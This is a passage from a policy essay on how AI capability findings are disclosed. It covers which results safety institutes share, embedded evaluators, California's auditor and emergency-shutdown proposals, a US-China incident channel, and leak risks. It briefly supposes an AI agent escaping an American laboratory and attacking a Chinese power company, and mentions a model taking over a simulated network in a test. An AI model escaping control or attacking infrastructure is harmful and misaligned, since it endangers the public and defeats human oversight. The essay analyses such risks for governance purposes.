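- **"No Brainers"** are safe to share by default. They include standards for running evaluations and definitions of an AI incident.
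- **The "Gray Area"** needs a decision case by case. Thurnherr puts capability forecasts and detailed test methods here, along with the results of evaluations once the model is on the market.
- **"High Trust" information** should stay out of the network for now, although an institute might share it with a close ally. Examples are model weights and the results of evaluations before release.

Suppose the British institute finds that a new model can take over a company's simulated network in six out of ten attempts. The rules for running such a test are a No Brainer. The exact prompts and tools that got the model to attack are in the Gray Area, because they could help other institutes repeat the test but also help criminals repeat the attack. The score is High Trust until the developer releases the model, and then moves to the Gray Area. The institute might then share the score but withhold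 the flaws that the model exploited.

A bare score is worth guarding because it can show that a capability is achievable. Thurnherr warns that leaked results could guide competitors or criminals towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. She also worries that if an institute shares a company's secrets too freely and cannot compel disclosure, the company can stop cooperating.

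This scheme is sensible for a model that will soon be released, but works badly for one that stays inside the company. The model's score would remain High Trust for as long as the developer kept the model internal, which is when other governments have the fewest other ways to learn about it. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced without a general release, would also have been hard to place. Sorting by what is already public might work better than sorting by release. After Anthropic published its own scores, a foreign institute learned little secret information from a British score confirming them, but gained a reason to believe them.

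Thurnherr calls her framework provisional and says its categories need finer divisions. She also expects the balance to shift if the institutes gain legal powers over companies, because the institutes would then depend less on the companies' goodwill.

### Evaluators inside the company

A company can also let outsiders see almost everything but limit what they repeat. In September 2026, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who come from an independent organisation and work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic showed what such access can produce, and the White House accord also relies on outside auditors.

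An embedded evaluator could tell rivals what they need to know and little else. Suppose two developers agree not to use a new model to improve its successor for 60 days. An evaluator in each company could report each week whether the company was keeping the agreement, without revealing scores or methods. Like the missile sensor that Coe and Vaynman describe, these reports would cover one narrow question. They could provide much of the detection that sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models, while revealing much less than publication would.

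These rules work only if evaluators are honest and free to speak. According to CalMatters, METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they keep getting work. The state's advisers want it to license auditors and consider having officials, not companies, assign them to evaluations. California is already setting up a public list of auditors under a law that Newsom signed in the autumn, but the list will help with only part of the problem.

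People also move easily between regulators, the companies they regulate and the groups that advise both. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one now works for the California office that receives the incident reports, one for Anthropic and one for OpenAI. These moves spread expertise to places that need it, but they also mean that an evaluator may be judging a future employer.

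Whom the evaluator reports to matters most for Bostrom's worry about expropriation. An evaluator who answers to a non-profit and publishes only conclusions gives the state a limited view of the company. Under California's proposals, by contrast, licensed verifiers would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. State officials could also order a company to halt a model immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control.

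Under the proposal, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed. The company could ask a court to suspend it. The June export order had no such limits. But Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state also wants power to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. A regulator with unredacted findings and both of these powers could control much of a company's work without owning any of its shares.

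### Telling a rival state

After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks. Axios reported that the American side called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The governments planned their next exchange for November.

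The idea of such a channel predates the current race. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, recommended hotlines and incident-sharing between states, based on a workshop that OpenAI helped to host. Such measures are usually voluntary and can start small, so governments that would never sign a treaty may accept them. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and attacks a Chinese power company. A call to explain that it was an accident and how to recognise the agent could prevent retaliation. The caller would have to reveal that an American system could carry out such an attack, but the Chinese government would already know that from the damage.

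An incident channel reveals less than an exchange of test scores would. It also does less to slow a race, because neither side learns what the other is about to build. Shoker and colleagues note that states are often reluctant to accept security agreements that require much transparency about their capabilities.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which work rivals could share at an acceptable risk. It warns that cooperation could help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to plant a hidden flaw in shared software. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers are risky to share because they touch on weapons secrets. Methods for verifying agreements, and shared protocols, look safer. The paper cites a Cold War precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States decided to explain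 to the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked.

In 2024 the American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva and agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement required a government to reveal its best model. If the new channel covers capabilities as well as incidents, each side will have to consider what the other might do with bad news. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which states slow each other down by threatening to sabotage advanced projects. That threat works only if each state can see into its rival's projects.

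### Three audiences compared

Disclosure affects foresight, racing and expropriation differently depending on who receives the information. The entries below assume that the information is accurate and does not leak.

| Who learns of the capability | Foresight | Racing | Expropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Widest, since anyone can prepare or check the claim | Rivals learn it too, and may speed up or slow down | The state can see a target, but courts, voters and the press can see the state |
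| A regulator only | Depends on a few officials | Little new pressure on rivals | Easiest, because few outsiders know what the state knows |
| Rivals only | Almost none for society | Can support an agreement to slow down, or show that the race is close | Little help to the home government, but a rival state may try theft or sabotage |

The middle row shows the main difficulty with targeted disclosure. Suppose a developer tells only the federal government that its new model can break into most banks. Competitors hear nothing, so they have no new reason to cut their safety tests. But officials now know that the model exists, how valuable it is, and that almost nobody else knows about it. They could demand exclusive use of it without any shareholder, journalist or member of Congress knowing there was anything to object to.

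How one judges a private briefing to the government depends partly on what one thinks of state control. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, believe a US government project to build advanced AI would carry a low risk of misuse by terrorists or criminals, but high risks of loss of control, war and a lasting bad regime. On that view, a private briefing that leads to such a project does great harm even if it never alarms a rival company. Someone who trusts the government more than the company would see the same briefing as the system working properly.

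A developer could reduce the danger by informing a government that cannot take over the company. The European Commission can fine an American company or restrict its sales in Europe, but it can't seize a laboratory in San Francisco. California can regulate a laboratory but would struggle to run it. Dividing the information between several authorities also makes it harder for any one of them to act alone and unnoticed. However, American officials might well object to a foreign regulator learning first about a model with military uses. California can also forward incident reports to Washington, which makes dividing the information less effective within the United States.

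### Leaks and the loss of public scrutiny

Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each one independently has a 2% chance of leaking a result, the chance that at least one does is about 4% with two recipients and 18% with ten. A rival with good spies is the most likely to benefit. Competitors then learn the result while the public still doesn't, which combines the disadvantages of openness and secrecy. Stalin, for example, knew about the Manhattan Project when most of Congress did not.

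Secrecy also withholds information from people who could correct a regulator's mistakes. If the law had kept Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models in a confidential file, no outside expert could have used it to question the June export order. Critics made a related complaint about SB 53 soon after it passed. CalMatters (2025) reported that SB 53's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility" because the incident reports go to the state.

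Delaying public disclosure is a partial compromise. A developer could tell a regulator about a dangerous capability immediately and the public a few months later, after software makers had fixed the relevant flaws or the leader had finished its safety work. The right delay is hard to choose. The median leading model stays in first place for about seven weeks, so most capability news would be of little use to a rival after three months. But a year's delay, as with California's summaries, would be too long for the news to help anyone prepare.

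Legislators could also require officials to publish, within a fixed time, any order or request they make to a developer after receiving confidential information about its models. A company would still have to trust the regulator with the details, but a takeover would be harder to keep secret. The public learned of the June export order only because Anthropic chose to announce it, and a company that had been promised a government contract might not have done so.
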